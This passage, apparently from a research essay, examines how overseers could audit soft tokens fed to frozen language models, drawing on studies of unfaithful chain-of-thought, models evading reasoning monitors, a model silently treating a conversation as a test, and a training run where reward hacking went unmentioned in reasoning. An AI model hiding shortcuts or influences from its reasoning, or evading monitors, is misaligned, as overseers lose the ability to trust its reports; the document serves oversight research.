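where R is the reconstructing model. The describing model receives h in place of a word's embedding, so it reads the hidden state as a soft token. The reconstructions captured 60 to 80% of the variance in the hidden states. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model seemed to treat a conversation as a test without saying so.

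The descriptions also contain false statements. For a text about a royal dynasty, a description may name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the general themes more reliable than the details. The training objective does little to prevent such errors, since a description can identify a hidden state without being true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this criticism in its title. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system whose descriptions could be matched to the right hidden state among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although simple linear classifiers got more information from the same states.

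Activation oracles have a related weakness. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the hidden states and answer from that text. With soft tokens, an oracle might recover the question, solve it, and appear to have read the solution from the vectors. An oracle can also miss things. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports blind spots for particular concepts in fine-tuned oracles.

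Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether a description reveals that a hint caused an error, which is close to what an overseer of soft tokens needs to know. They showed Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a square beside each correct option, followed by one with the square beside a wrong option. If the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square to find out whether it had caused the error. A judge then tried to tell from the description alone whether the square was the cause. The judge's success improved only during the first 100 training steps. Changes to the method that helped on most other tests did not help here. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that hidden states may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

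Researchers trained these description models on hidden states from ordinary text. Soft tokens can produce hidden states that no text would, so the descriptions of those states may be less reliable.

### Hints the reader cannot see

The remaining evidence is the text that follows the soft tokens. Like a hint in a prompt, a soft token comes before the reasoning and can change the answer. Experiments with visible hints therefore give some idea of how often the text would reveal a soft token's influence.

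Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, asked models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favors a certain option. When a hint changed the answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so newer models may behave differently. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found further examples of reasoning that does not reveal its real causes, without planting hints. They also cite a training method from 2026 that gained 35 percentage points in tests with planted hints but only two on ordinary benchmark questions.

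Soft tokens are harder to oversee than ordinary hints, which an overseer can find by reading the prompt. The frozen model may also be unable to describe how the vectors affected it. SoftCoT's Llama prompt mentions hints from a weaker assistant, so the model could comment on them, but Xu and colleagues did not report whether it does.

How much an overseer can learn from the text probably depends on what the soft tokens change. If they supply a wrong intermediate result in a calculation, a careful reader may notice that the number doesn't follow from the earlier steps. But if they influence which of four options the model picks, the model may simply write a justification for that option. On HellaSwag, INTACT nearly eliminates the written reasoning, so an overseer has little text to check.

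### The case for keeping reasoning monitorable

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should preserve the ability to monitor written reasoning. A transformer can perform only a limited number of sequential operations before it produces a token. For a long enough problem, it has to store intermediate results in its text, where a monitor can read them. Korbak and colleagues call this ability to monitor fragile, because developers could lose it by training the model on how its reasoning looks or by moving the reasoning into vectors. They recommend that developers measure monitorability and consider the results when deciding how to train and deploy a model.

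*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) responds to the discouraging results from experiments with hints. A model can use a simple hint without mentioning it, but it cannot so easily hide a calculation that it needs to write down. On tasks that required such reasoning, models evaded monitors only with substantial help, such as detailed instructions or repeated optimization against the monitor. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* responds to the concern about vectors. It gives evidence that current latent models mostly follow readable steps, though the models it studied had at most about 1 billion parameters and solved school mathematics.

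By this argument, SoftCoT and INTACT are much less worrying than a system that reasons only in vectors, because their frozen models still write out most of a mathematical solution. The argument is less reassuring for multiple-choice questions that the model can answer in a few dozen words, since it may not need the text to reach those answers.

### Pressure on the written reasoning

In October 2026, Google published evidence from a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning reward through shortcuts instead of doing the task) had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026) describe the run in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, and Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning,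 while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

If the 26% is a fair measure of the increase in shortcuts, silent shortcuts became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4/11.2 = 4.1). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. In a comparable run where the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the decline. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

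Training soft tokens through a loss on written reasoning could create similar pressure. This is an inference from the loss functions, and the published experiments on SoftCoT and INTACT do not test it. SoftCoT's loss trains the soft tokens to make worked solutions more probable, and those solutions never mention a hint from an assistant. Soft tokens would therefore have a higher loss if they led the model to comment on the hint than if they changed its answer without comment.

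INTACT's preservation term is closer to Google's accident. It penalizes differences between the frozen model's predictions with and without soft tokens, along the text that the model writes with them. Suppose the model has a 0.1% chance of starting a remark about where a number came from, and the soft tokens raise it to 20%. That position adds 0.22 to the divergence, whereas soft tokens that never prompt the remark add nothing. The first stage therefore discourages visible traces of the soft tokens. INTACT's second stage then rewards correct answers however the model reaches them, which encourages any influence that improves the answer.

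The effect may be weaker than in Google's run for three reasons. The preservation term also penalizes changes to the answer itself, so it does not single out honest remarks. Training changes only the encoder, so the frozen model's weights cannot learn to conceal anything. For most of the training questions, the developer wants a correct answer, and the questions offered few shortcuts worth hiding. A direct test would be to train encoders with and without the preservation term, then compare how often the written reasoning accounts for an answer that the soft tokens changed.

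### Logging and removing soft tokens

Soft tokens help an overseer because they are few and their positions are known. For Llama-3.1-8B, INTACT's 16 vectors contain 65,536 numbers, or about 131 kilobytes at 16 bits each. An operator can store them with every request and later replay the request with the same vectors, altered ones or none. Fine-tuning may change billions of weights, and those changes affect every token the model processes. An auditor can still compare a fine-tuned model with the original, but cannot trace the effect on one answer to a few vectors.

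Running the comparison may also be more informative than reading the vectors. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI system a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked it to predict whether the change would alter the model's behavior. Activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and a third tool for reading hidden states did not improve its predictions for either of the two models they studied. In cases where the change did alter the behavior, the autoencoder's descriptions attributed the behavior to what was changed only 0.6% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone with access to the model could make the change and observe the result. In one of their examples, a model misdescribed a short program in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed two of the program's parameters.

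An audit of soft tokens could work the same way. The auditor chooses a behavior, such as picking a certain option or refusing a request, and samples many answers to the same questions with and without the soft tokens. Thirty samples per version are enough to detect a change as large as the one in the example. Rarer behaviors take many more. If soft tokens raise a behavior's rate from 1% to 3%, the auditor needs about 880 samples per version for the difference to reach three standard errors.

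The auditor can also score a single finished output y twice, without generating anything new:

s_t = log p(y_t | x, v, y_<t) − log p(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here x is the question, v is the soft tokens, and s_t is the amount by which they favored the t-th token. Suppose the model chose option B, which had a probability of 0.9 with the soft tokens and 0.3 without them, after the same written reasoning. Then s_t is log 3 = 1.10 at that letter. A large value there means the written reasoning alone did not determine the answer, and the overseer should not accept that reasoning as the explanation. If the large values are instead at the start of the solution, where the model chose its approach, the overseer can see what changed and judge the remaining steps as usual.

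Removing the soft tokens from Llama-3.1-8B without a chat template would also change whether the model stops after its answer, so removal is not always the right comparison. The auditor can also replace the soft tokens with their averages over many questions, or swap or shuffle them.

Such an audit can show that the soft tokens changed an answer, but not why. It also covers only the questions the auditor tries. It is harder to do for MemGen than for SoftCoT and INTACT, because removing an early group of soft tokens changes the text from which MemGen computes all later ones.
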